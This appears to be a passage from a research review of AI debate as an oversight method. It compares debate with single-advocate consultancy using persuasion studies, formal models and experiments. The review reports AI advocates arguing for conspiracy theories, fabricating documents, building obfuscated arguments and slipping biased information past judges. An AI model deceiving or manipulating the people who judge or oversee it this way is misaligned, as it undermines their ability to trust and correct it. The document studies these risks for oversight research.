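Political scientists have made a similar comparison using frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasise one consideration over others. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. One frame emphasised free speech and the other public safety. In a second experiment, on government spending for the poor, one frame emphasised the chance to get ahead and the other the prospect of higher taxes. People who heard a single frame moved toward the position it supported, while those who heard both mostly took the position that fitted their existing values.

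The rival frames cancelled each other's influence, which returned people to their own principles. That is arguably the right result when a debate is about values, but it may not help settle a question of fact, because a judge who started with a mistaken belief would return to it.

Rival frames don't always cancel each other out. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) varied how strong competing frames were and how often people met them, using a hate group's rally and a proposal to limit urban growth as the issues. A frame's strength mattered more than repetition. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to offset each other, but when one was stronger, it usually prevailed, even if people met the weaker one more often.

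Chong and Druckman measured a frame's strength by asking other people in advance how effective it was. A strong frame is therefore one that people find compelling, whether or not it is accurate. Competition between frames helps people find the truth only to the extent that they find true arguments more compelling. The experiments cannot test whether they do, because neither policy question has a correct answer.

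Showing both sides can even leave people with a less accurate view of the evidence. Critics of journalism call it false balance when a report gives equal space to two opposing experts even though nearly all other experts agree with one of them. Derek Koehler, who had worked on the legal-dispute experiments, tested its effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). Participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed.

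The comments made people worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. They also made people less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where the panel was nearly united. People could see the full count the whole time, so they had the information they needed to discount the lone dissenter.

Koehler measured how much people thought experts agreed, rather than who they thought was right, and the experts in his study did not respond to each other. A rebuttal might have revealed how weak the minority's case was. Still, debate experiments that assign opposite answers give both equal space even when the evidence strongly favors one, and a judge could mistake the equal space for a sign that the question is close. The 2018 debate proposal has less of this problem because it allows the two agents to agree.

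### Experts with opposed interests

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, staged contests on questions with known answers. They gave 324 students two-option maths problems from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Students had 60 seconds for each problem, and they gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone.

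The other students, whom the researchers called jurors, first heard from two experts, fellow students whom the researchers had picked at random and shown the correct answer. Each expert told the jurors "a" or "b" and was free to lie. One expert gained 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every juror who answered wrongly. The other expert's pay was the reverse. With the usual 11 jurors, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The jurors knew that one expert was on their side and the other was against them, but not which was which.

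Competition alone had little effect. Jurors earned 5.6 cents more per problem than the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A right answer earns a dollar more than a wrong one, so if everyone answers, each extra cent per problem is an extra percentage point of accuracy.

The article's abstract nonetheless concludes that competition on its own improves decisions. Jurors did score significantly higher on a different measure, whether they answered a problem correctly. But that measure counts a blank as a wrong answer, so jurors who guessed instead of leaving a blank would score higher without having learned anything.

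The improvement also came from problems on which both experts told the truth, where jurors were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. Once the researchers separated out these cases, competition brought no significant gain on either measure. Jurors apparently assumed that two rivals who agreed were probably right, which was a good rule because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. When the experts disagreed, jurors saw only an "a" from one and a "b" from the other, so they had little basis for choosing between them.

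The researchers then added conditions modelled on courts. In some versions, experts paid $1, $5 or $15 for any lie. In others, the researchers checked the statements, either always or half the time, and silently replaced false ones with the correct answer. In some of these versions, experts caught lying also paid a fine. In two more versions, the experts exchanged reasons.

| Added condition | Experts' truth-telling, compared with competition alone | Jurors' earnings per problem, compared with working alone |
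|---|---|---|
| None | – | +5.6 cents (not significant) |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 points | +29.0 cents |
| $5 penalty | +45 points | +24.9 cents |
| $1 penalty | +41 points | +23.0 cents |
| Certain check | +22 points (not significant) | +24.3 cents |
| Certain check, $1 fine | +46 points | +30.0 cents |
| Certain check, $2 fine | Experts always truthful | +34.4 cents |
| 50% check | +5 points (not significant) | +0.7 cents (not significant) |
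| 50% check, $1 fine | +41 points | +19.0 cents |
| 50% check, $2 fine | +35 points | +12.8 cents |
| Reasons, free | −11 points (not significant) | +12.9 cents |
| Reasons, $1 per statement | −5 points (not significant) | +15.1 cents |

Penalties produced large gains, and small penalties worked almost as well as large ones. Experts who cared only about money should have been willing to risk $1 for the chance to win $5.50 by fooling all the jurors. The students may have become reluctant to lie once the rules treated lying as an offence, but it would be risky to assume that every advocate would react the same way.

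The penalties for lying also worked by removing the disagreement. Experts who faced a penalty mostly told the truth, so jurors usually heard the same answer twice and could follow it. But this requires someone who can punish a lie because they already know the answer, as Boudreau and McCubbins did with their maths problems. For the questions that debate is meant to settle, a supervisor could at most penalise lies about details that are easy to check, such as whether a quotation appears in a text. Otherwise, debate penalises the advocate who loses, who is the liar only if the judge gets the verdict right.

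Even when statements were certain to be checked and jurors heard only true ones, some jurors still gave wrong answers. The researchers put this down to boredom, mistakes and curiosity about what would happen. In a related experiment by Boudreau, people answered 83% of problems correctly after hearing a single expert who was certain to be checked and faced a $2 fine. Judges can therefore score below 100% even when no dishonest advocate has persuaded them.

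A penalty can also help an audience only if the audience takes it into account. Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, tested whether people find a claim more convincing when told that the speaker made it in court or congressional testimony, where lying under oath is a crime. In many experiments, including several national surveys, telling people this rarely made a significant difference. Boudreau and McCubbins, by contrast, explained the penalties to their jurors and then gave them a paid quiz on the rules.

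In this older research, the versions in which experts exchanged reasons are the closest to debate. Each expert had up to three turns to defend an answer and respond to the other. They could choose from a short list of correct and incorrect reasons or write their own. The jurors then read a transcript and had 60 seconds to decide.

Here the expert on the jurors' side always told the truth and the other always lied, so the jurors could never rely on the experts agreeing. The jurors still earned 12.9 cents more per problem than people working alone when reasons were free, and 15.1 cents more when each statement cost the expert $1. The comparison with bare competition is less certain. With free reasons, the difference in correct answers was significant, but the difference in earnings fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.08).

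These gains came even though the experts faced no penalty or outside check, which supports the case for debate. But the subject helped, because students can often test for themselves, on the spot, a reason why a maths answer is right or wrong. The researchers also introduced the experts' reasons and their responses to each other at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gains.

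In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used the same experiments to examine which jurors benefited and on which problems. The jurors' SAT maths scores ranged from 450, at the 27th percentile, to a perfect 800. With competition alone, jurors with lower scores still made worse decisions than those with higher scores. Penalties, checks and exchanged reasons each helped the lower-scoring jurors enough to close the gap.

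An exchange of reasons could make up for a juror's lack of skill, at least in maths, but jurors who had read the experts' reasons still did significantly worse on difficult problems than on easy ones. The penalties and checks closed that gap only in some versions.

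## What can a one-sided result predict about a contest between two advocates?

An AI model arguing alone for a conspiracy theory moved people about as far as one arguing alone against it. In a debate, each would also attack the other's argument, and one-sided studies don't measure how well those attacks work. So we can't infer from this result that the two would draw before the same judge, or that the one with the slightly larger effect would win.

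A simple formula shows how much this matters. It uses log-odds. The odds on an answer are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so a belief of 50% is 0, a higher belief is positive and a lower one negative. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real debates:

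*L* = *L*₀ + (1 − *b*)*t* − (1 − *a*)*f*

The judge's log-odds for the true answer are *L*₀ before the debate and *L* after it. When each argues alone, the advocate of the true answer raises the judge's log-odds by *t*, and the advocate of the false answer lowers them by *f*. (In the formula for judge accuracy, *t* and *f* were acceptance rates.) In the debate, the true side's reply removes a fraction *a* of *f*, and the false side's reply removes a fraction *b* of *t*.

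In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o moved people about 12 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory and about 14 when it argued for one. Shifts of that size would take a judge who starts at 50% to 62% belief in the truth after hearing only the true side, and to 36% after hearing only the false side. That makes *t* about 0.49 and *f* about 0.58.

| Replies | *a* | *b* | Judge's final belief in the true answer |
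|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| True side replies better | 0.5 | 0.2 | 53% |
| False side replies better | 0.2 | 0.5 | 45% |

A judge who picks whichever answer seems more likely is right in the second row and wrong in the other two, although *t* and *f* are the same in all three. One-sided studies measure *t* and *f* but not *a* or *b*, so the same data are consistent with debate favoring either the true answer or the false one. The verdict also depends on the judge's starting point. With the replies in the second row, a judge who began at 45% would end at 48% and still choose wrongly.

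Even the correction that followed the persuasion, which took belief in the conspiracy 5.8 points below its starting level, isn't enough to determine *a*. If the correcting model's own case against the theory was as strong as a direct debunking, the formula implies that its rebuttals removed about 55% of the false push. If the model made no case of its own, the rebuttals removed about 140%, meaning the refuted claims ended up counting against the theory. Both figures also include the effect of the researchers' warning about the first model.

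### What the one-sided figures do constrain

One-sided results do show how effective the true side's reply must be. A judge who starts at 50% ends up favoring the truth only if *a* is greater than 1 − (1 − *b*)*t*/*f*. With the numbers above, the true side must remove at least 15% of the false push if the false side's reply has no effect, and at least 57% if that reply removes half of the true push.

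A larger *f* raises that threshold unless *t* grows with it. Claude Opus 4.6 was more persuasive than GPT-4o in both directions, but especially for the conspiracy. If its shifts applied to the same judge, the true side would have to remove 29% of the false push even if the false side's reply removed none of the true push. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive for the truth than for the conspiracy, so the false side would instead have to remove at least 40% of the true push.

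As long as *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, the judge in the GPT-4o example must end between 36% and 62%, so the debate can't mislead them more than the false advocate would alone. The judge could end outside that range if a reply turns an argument against the side that made it. For example, a judge who learns that an advocate invented a document may doubt everything else the advocate said, or even treat the invention as a sign that the other side is right.

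Whether removing 15% is easy depends on how the judge treats a partly refuted case. In the first conspiracy experiment, each conversation contained about 13 checkable claims relevant to the participant's theory, and roughly a quarter of the claims made for the conspiracy were false. Suppose each claim contributes equally to the case's persuasive effect, and the false side's reply has no effect. If the true side disproves one claim, the judge ends at 49%. If it disproves every false claim, the judge ends at 52%, barely favoring the truth, because most claims in the misleading case passed the fact-check.

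Irving and colleagues wanted judges to follow a much harsher rule, under which a debater wins by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. Disproving a single claim would then remove the whole push toward the false answer and leave the judge at 62%. But the same rule would defeat an honest advocate who got one detail wrong. It also works badly for some arguments, such as those that build a strong case from many pieces of weak evidence, where doubt about one piece shouldn't discredit the rest. For these, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if its advocate had overstated it. They thought this needed testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

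### Where the formula fails

The amounts of persuasion *t* and *f* probably vary with the setting, although the formula treats them as fixed. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI adviser was substantially more persuasive than a bare note giving the adviser's answer. Most of the large effects in one-sided studies come from conversations in which the persuader can respond to the listener's doubts, while debate judges often just read speeches. A speech contains more argument than the note but is less tailored than the conversation, so its persuasive effect may fall between theirs.

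An advocate may also argue differently when it expects an opponent. *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2007) analyses a dispute in which each party can distort the evidence in its own favour, but only at a cost. In their theory, each party distorts less when both testify than when it testifies alone. If AI advocates behaved this way, the push towards a false answer measured without an opponent would be larger than the push in a debate. But a language model can invent a document with almost no effort, so the theory's assumption that distortion is costly would not hold unless someone penalised it.

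The order of speeches can also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that the second speaker had an advantage when debaters spoke in turn. The second speaker can answer the first speaker's argument, which was made without knowing what the opponent would argue. Two equally able advocates could therefore have different values of *a* and *b*.

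In the same experiments, AI models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, even though arguments against those beliefs tended to score higher for quality in pairwise comparisons. In one-sided studies, the model usually has to promote a claim it would reject if asked directly. These studies could therefore understate how persuasive the model would be when defending a false claim it believes.

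Replies may also make the judge trust both sides less. Haw (2012) argued in *Adversarial Economics in Antitrust Litigation* that courtroom contests between expert economists can make small disagreements look important and settled questions look deadlocked. In the formula, a judge who stops believing either advocate has *a* and *b* both close to 1, and ends close to where they began. This does no harm if the judge began with the right answer, but a judge who gave it only a 30% chance would still favor the wrong one, however good the evidence against it.

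The average final belief also doesn't determine how many judges reach the correct verdict. If judges' average belief in the correct answer is 53%, every judge might have ended at 53% and chosen correctly. But 60 judges in 100 might instead have ended at 40% and the other 40 at 72.5%, in which case most verdicts would be wrong. The conspiracy experiments give a reason to worry about this, because they found similar average effects but very different numbers of large shifts.

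It also matters whether the advocates for the true and false answers persuade the same people. If the same people respond to both, the effects largely cancel and everyone ends near their starting point. If different people respond to each, both advocates make converts and the verdicts split. A study in which each participant hears only one advocate can't distinguish these cases.

### When rivals can withhold facts but not invent them

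In one situation, competition leads to the right decision without anyone having to measure *a* and *b*. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied decisions based on information from people with a stake in them. They assumed that the information is verifiable, meaning that an interested party can withhold a fact but can't pass off a false one as true.

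Suppose a town council has to decide whether to keep an old bridge open. Engineers have written five inspection reports. Three pass the bridge and two fail it, and anyone who read all five would keep it open. The council doesn't know how many reports there are and follows the majority of those it sees. A ferry company wants the bridge closed, and a haulage firm wants it open. Both have all five reports and can show or withhold any of them, but they can't forge the engineers' stamps.

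If only the ferry company speaks, it shows the two failures and the council closes the bridge. If both speak, the argument for a correct decision goes as follows:

1. Suppose the council is about to close the bridge, which is not what it would do if it had read everything.
2. Because the two companies want opposite outcomes, one of them prefers the fully informed decision. Here it is the haulage firm.
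3. The haulage firm can get that decision by showing the three passes. The ferry company has only two failures to set against them and can't produce more.
4. The mistaken decision therefore can't survive, because a company that wants to correct it is always able to. Had three reports failed the bridge, the ferry company would have been the one to correct the mistake.

The council may not see every report, because once the haulage firm has shown three passes, the ferry company may not bother to show any failures. But the council still makes the decision it would have made with all five reports, without thinking about what either company might be hiding.

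A shrewder council could decide correctly after hearing only from the ferry company. If it knew that five reports existed and that the company wanted the bridge closed, it could assume that any report the company withheld was a pass, since the company would have shown any failure. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed. When the decision maker is neither, competition is not generally enough by itself, but it can be if the competitors' interests are sufficiently opposed.

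Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, state the condition more generally: whatever the truth is, at least one informant must want the audience to know it, and the audience must hear from every informant. Their example is the Crédit Mobilier affair, a nineteenth-century American scandal over bribes paid mainly to Republican congressmen. Democratic newspapers reported more of the key facts than Republican ones, and a reader who read both was well placed to learn what had happened.

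Rivalry without that condition can even reduce what people learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, described two drug companies that can each reveal how well their own drug works, but not the rival's. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company sells to 34% of patients if both reveal their results, but only 25% if both stay silent. Both still hide their results, because whatever one company does, the other gains by staying silent. Revealing its results would show most patients that its drug won't work for them and send them to the competitor. If each company can also reveal the facts about the other's drug, there is an equilibrium in which patients learn all the facts about both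 drugs.

### Testing the assumptions against AI advocates

The opposed interests are easy to arrange. Carro and colleagues, for example, assigned each AI debater a statement, told it that winning was the main objective and forbade it from conceding. The debaters can also discuss both answers, so they avoid the drug companies' problem.

The debaters' interests conflict only over the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, pointed out that a debater usually has several ways to win and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. A debater who correctly argues that a medicine is safe might pick studies that make a particular manufacturer look good. The opponent gains nothing by objecting if the objection wouldn't change the verdict. Holland and colleagues analysed a formal version of debate in which a debater can slip the judge a little extra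 information each round. The total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. They proposed having the opponent look for persistent bias across rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

The theory also requires that the side helped by a fact knows it and can demonstrate it. A second copy of the same model can supply a fact that the first leaves out, but not one that neither knows. A debater who knows that an argument is wrong also can't always show why. Michael and colleagues describe "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a long case from many small steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can confidently identify the faulty step. In the bridge example, this would be like the haulage firm knowing that the bridge was sound but having no report to prove it.

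AI advocates most obviously break the assumption that neither side makes false statements. Suppose the ferry company can forge four convincing reports of failure. The council now sees six failures and three passes, and closes the bridge. The haulage firm can say that four of the failures are fakes, but it would have the same reason to say so if they were real, and it could forge reports of its own. Step 3 of the argument then fails, because showing the true reports no longer secures the right decision. Something close to this happened in the Crédit Mobilier affair, when one Republican paper announced that the whole story had been proved false, and anyone who read both sides had to work out which paper was lying.

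The theory applies much better to advocates that mislead with accurate facts, as GPT-4o did when told not to lie, because an opponent who knows the missing context has a strong incentive to supply it. This suggests that combining an opponent with a rule against false claims would work better than using either alone. The rule limits fabrication, which an opponent may be unable to prove, and the opponent can point out omissions.

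In theory, competition between advocates doesn't help a judge who can check nothing they say when they can lie without penalty. Boudreau and McCubbins started from this prediction in their experiments with paid experts. They expected jurors to ignore the two rival experts, since either might be lying, and to do no better than people working alone, unless the experts gave reasons clear enough for jurors to check the answer themselves.

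*Dueling experts and imperfect verification* (Yee, 2008) models a case between perfect verification and none. Rival experts can fabricate evidence, and the judge sometimes mistakes good evidence for bad and bad for good. In equilibrium, an expert presents good evidence when it supports their side and fabricates evidence when it doesn't. The experts therefore always contradict each other, but, as Yee notes, the judge always receives whatever good evidence exists.

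A judge who is shown genuine evidence may still fail to recognise it. Suppose the judge sees one genuine document and one fabricated document, independently classifies each correctly with probability *q*, and tosses a coin if both look genuine or both look fake. The chance of a correct verdict is *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*), which equals *q*. A judge who can tell genuine documents from fabricated ones 70% of the time therefore reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, and one who can't tell them apart does no better than chance. The second advocate has made sure that the judge sees the genuine document, and can raise accuracy further only by helping the judge recognise it.

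A judge may be able to find the truth in a debate without checking everything. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that surprisingly little has to be provable when the judge knows that the speakers want different outcomes. For example, a judge might accept any claim that the opponent doesn't disprove. This rule works if an opponent can disprove every false claim and no true one, even when nobody can directly prove the true claims. The judge would then reject an invented quotation from a text the judge can search, but might accept an invented eyewitness, because the opponent may have no way to disprove the claim.

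Some recent debate protocols are designed to include this kind of check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. If a claim is wrong, the opponent can efficiently find a flawed part of it to show the human judge. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, and that reply might depend on the strategy in a complicated way. The new protocol makes the opponent's task easier, but the judge still has to recognise the flaw.

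The remaining assumption is that the judge can take in the evidence. The council in the example only had to count to five, but AI advocates can produce far more claims than a person has time to consider. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that their own analysis assumes no informant can drown out the others with useless messages. Milgrom and Roberts's result is also only that the judge makes the same decision as they would with all the relevant facts, and a judge who misunderstands those facts can still decide wrongly.

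## Do judges reach the truth more often with two opposed AI advocates than with one?

In theory, two opposed advocates should help a judge find the truth if they can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The early experiments that favored debate over consultancy (a single advocate) nearly met that condition. The advocates had read a story that the judge had not, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right about 10 percentage points more often with two advocates than with one. Results were less consistent when the judge could see the same evidence as the advocates, or when the lone advocate could choose its own answer.

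### Stories the judge had not read

In the first attempts with this kind of material, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had human debaters argue for one or two turns. They found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues.

Michael and colleagues then gave skilled debaters more space to argue. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both advocates and judges on questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation. A consultant had double both limits, so that judges could see the same amount of text per round in either condition.

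Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Consultants who defended the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants argued for each answer, those who defended the true one convinced the judge about 88% of the time, and roughly three in four consultancy errors came from sessions where the consultant defended the false answer.

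In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultancies ran longer than debates, with an average of 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7, and revealed more of the story, 5.8% compared with 3.5%. Judges with one advocate were still less accurate, because the person choosing the passages often wanted to hide the answer.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters might therefore raise accuracy further, although dishonest debaters would improve too. The study's design also weakens the comparison, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the group of participants changed in between.

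When both conditions were repeated with GPT-4 as the advocate, debate lost its lead. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers, and judges still chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where it did so. An opponent adds little when the judge can already tell that the lone advocate is defending a false answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges reached the truth more often with two opposed AI advocates than with one. They used the same collection of stories and a more persuasive advocate. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Over three rounds, debaters had up to 150 words a turn and consultants, who argued alone, had up to 300.

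| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges were 21 paid annotators whom the researchers had trained and selected over several weeks. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they questioned the advocates themselves and when they only read a finished transcript. In consultancy, the human judges' 78% accuracy implies a truth advantage of 56 points. The AI judges' 54% implies an advantage of only 8 points, meaning that they accepted a consultant's answer almost as often when it was false as when it was true. The AI judges did much better when they could compare two cases.

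### What happened as advocates became more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also varied the advocates' skill. They built 20 debaters from four language models by changing how many drafts each debater wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. They ran a tournament among the debaters and gave each an Elo rating based on its results, as in chess. Judges were more accurate when both debaters had high ratings. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as consultants won more often.

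The formula for judge accuracy, ½ + ½(*t* − *f*), explains the decline in consultancy. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 85% of the time when defending the truth (*t*) and 45% when defending a falsehood (*f*), which gives an accuracy of 70%. If the consultant becomes more persuasive and the rates rise to 95% and 75%, accuracy falls to 60%. The consultant had less room to improve when defending the truth. Khan and colleagues similarly suggested that, because developers had trained these models to be honest, they began as good advocates of correct answers and bad advocates of wrong ones, so selecting for persuasiveness improved their advocacy of wrong answers more.

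Two debaters can't both win, so when both become more persuasive, accuracy depends on which side gains more. In the tournament, the side defending the correct answer gained more, because the gap between a model's ratings when defending correct and wrong answers was larger for more persuasive debaters. The researchers selected arguments only for their effect on a judge and never gave the selecting model the correct answer, so the improvement in accuracy was a by-product of selecting for persuasiveness.

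The results from New York fit this pattern. When skilled people replaced GPT-4 as advocates, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. But the people and GPT-4 differed in more than persuasiveness, since GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round and often repeated passages it had already used.

The trend was weaker outside these stories, when Kenton and colleagues tested debaters of different strengths on a wider range of text tasks. Every debater did better when defending the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill, and stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only slightly. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts raised a debater's rating without significantly changing judge accuracy.

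The false side may also have been weaker than it could have been. Khan and colleagues noticed that their models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer to defend. To reduce this, they used the most tempting wrong answer to each question and revised the models' instructions. A model that defended wrong answers as readily as right ones might still have narrowed the true side's lead. Picking the best of 16 drafts also optimizes the arguments for winning much less strongly than training a model to win would.

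### When the judge sees the same evidence

In the story experiments, the advocates could see evidence that the judge could not, which is called information asymmetry. In this set-up, a second advocate can supply facts that the first left out and help the judge assess the arguments.

Suppose the question is who caused a spaceship to crash. A consultant arguing for the false answer blames the engineer and quotes a line in which the engineer works alone on the engine. In a debate, the opponent quotes a later line in which the captain admits cutting the fuel supply. The judge can then take the answer from the story without weighing either side's reasoning, just as if someone had handed them that page.

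Kenton and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, the advocate in their main experiments, nine tasks to see how far debate's benefits extend beyond supplying facts. In three tasks, the advocates had read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one used questions about images. Four AI models of varying ability acted as judges.

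On the hidden-article tasks, three of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. The exception was Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

When no article was hidden from the judges, debate mostly lost its advantage over answering alone. On the five text tasks, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no disadvantage for debate to offset.

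Judges were still more accurate after a debate than after assigned consultancy on these tasks. But they did about as well after a debate as they did alone, so the difference came largely from consultancy making them less accurate. Researchers comparing one advocate with two can see this only if they also test judges who hear no advocate.

Khan and colleagues found more evidence that supplying facts matters. They limited advocates to verified quotations from the story in one test and to arguments without quotations in another. In both debate and consultancy, an AI judge did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. The arguments seem to have helped the false side more than the true one, while the quotations helped the true side.

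Information asymmetry can also arise outside these experiments. An AI system might read thousands of documents that its supervisor has no time to open, and an opponent who points to the one that matters would be useful. But a future system may also reason better than its supervisor. Experiments with hidden stories provide little evidence about that case, and Kenton and colleagues' results for tasks without a hidden story are only mildly encouraging. Khan and colleagues limited their conclusions to debates in which advocates can provide verified evidence. They wrote that without it, the advocate for the false answer could make up a different story.

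### How the choice of baseline changes debate's lead

Every consultancy figure so far comes from assigned consultancy, in which the consultant must defend a false answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this share partly so that judges would start at even odds in both conditions. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use, in which a model usually gives its own best answer and is often right.

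Kenton and colleagues tested this with the existing assigned sessions, keeping only those in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it gave when asked directly. These consultants argued for the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

If the consultant argues for the truth in a share *c* of sessions, the judge's accuracy is *ct* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*), where *t* and *f* are again the rates at which the judge accepts true and false advocates. The table applies this to the New York judges, for whom *t* was about 88% and *f* about 40%, and to an imaginary judge who always agrees with the consultant. Debate's lead is the 84% accuracy of the New York debates minus the accuracy with a consultant. Because the calculation combines two experiments, it's only an illustration.

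| Share of consultants arguing for the truth | Accuracy of the New York judges | Debate's lead | Accuracy of a judge who always agrees | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 24 points | 0% | 84 points |
| 50% (assigned) | 74% | 10 points | 50% | 34 points |
| 71% | 80% | 4 points | 71% | 13 points |
| 84% | 84% | None | 84% | None |
| 88% | 85% | −1 point | 88% | −4 points |

The New York judges meet fewer lies in the bottom row than in the top one, but they are no better at spotting them. At these rates, debate's lead disappears once the consultant is right about 86% of the time.

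Kenton and colleagues got similar results. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own choice and the other opposes it. On the remaining tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

However, overall accuracy does not show how often judges catch wrong answers, which matters for supervision. In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected more of the correct answers but also far more of the wrong ones. A judge who always agrees with a consultant that is right 88% of the time will score 88% and catch no errors. If developers used that judge's verdicts as rewards, they would reinforce all 12 mistakes in every hundred answers.

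The better baseline therefore depends on the purpose. If the goal is to get the most accurate answers from a usually honest model, open consultancy is the harder baseline for debate to beat. Assigned consultancy is more useful for testing whether a judge can resist a model that argues well for something false.

One-sided persuasion studies resemble assigned consultancy because the researchers choose which side the model argues, as Costello and colleagues did. A study that assigns only false claims corresponds to the top row of the table, where debate has its largest lead. Unlike most survey participants, consultancy judges are protected by knowing from the start that the advocate may be defending a falsehood.

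### Ordinary participants and unfamiliar science

The judges in New York and in Khan and colleagues' study had long practice at the task. Carro and colleagues recruited ordinary online participants, who are more like the people in persuasion studies. Carro and colleagues' five experiments with human judges had 507 participants in total. The ten topics Claude Opus 4.5 argued about were developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules.

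One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned such flights and that the ban held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea wasn't viable. The advocate of the true statement brought up Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The opposing advocate replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

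Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft existed or that they did not. The researchers used the answers to balance the numbers who started with true and false beliefs. Each participant then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. Some read a three-round debate between two copies of the model, while others questioned a single consultant. Everyone then chose again. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, and the advocates had no tool for verifying quotations.

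| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Correct after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Average confidence before | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| Average confidence after | 73.4 | 67.9 |

Accuracy rose significantly after debate (*p* = 0.028) and fell slightly, but not significantly, after consultancy. Yet consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did, by 16 points compared with about 10.

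A significant change in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Carro and colleagues tested the change within each condition, but their human results include no direct test of debate against consultancy. The groups also started 10 points apart, perhaps partly because 60% of the consultancy group held the true general belief, compared with 51% of the debate group.

By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the debate group was 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group after the sessions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 24 points, so the final scores alone don't show that debate was better. But the debate group had been less accurate before the sessions. Among people who began with the right answer, 4 of 38 abandoned it after a debate and 18 of 41 after a consultancy. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 19 of 54 corrected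 it after a debate and 16 of 39 after a consultancy. If both groups had started at 50% and changed their minds at these rates, the debate group would have finished about 14 points ahead, with an interval from roughly 0 to 27 points.

For these participants, having an opponent helped mainly by protecting them from being misled. A lone consultant corrected mistaken people about as often as a debate did, but talked far more people out of a correct answer.

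Some of the difference between debate and consultancy may have causes other than the number of advocates. Each advocate had up to 100 words a turn in both conditions, so judges in the debate group saw about twice as much argument. They also read a finished transcript, while the consultancy group held a conversation. Debate judges earned more on average, at £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for consultancy judges.

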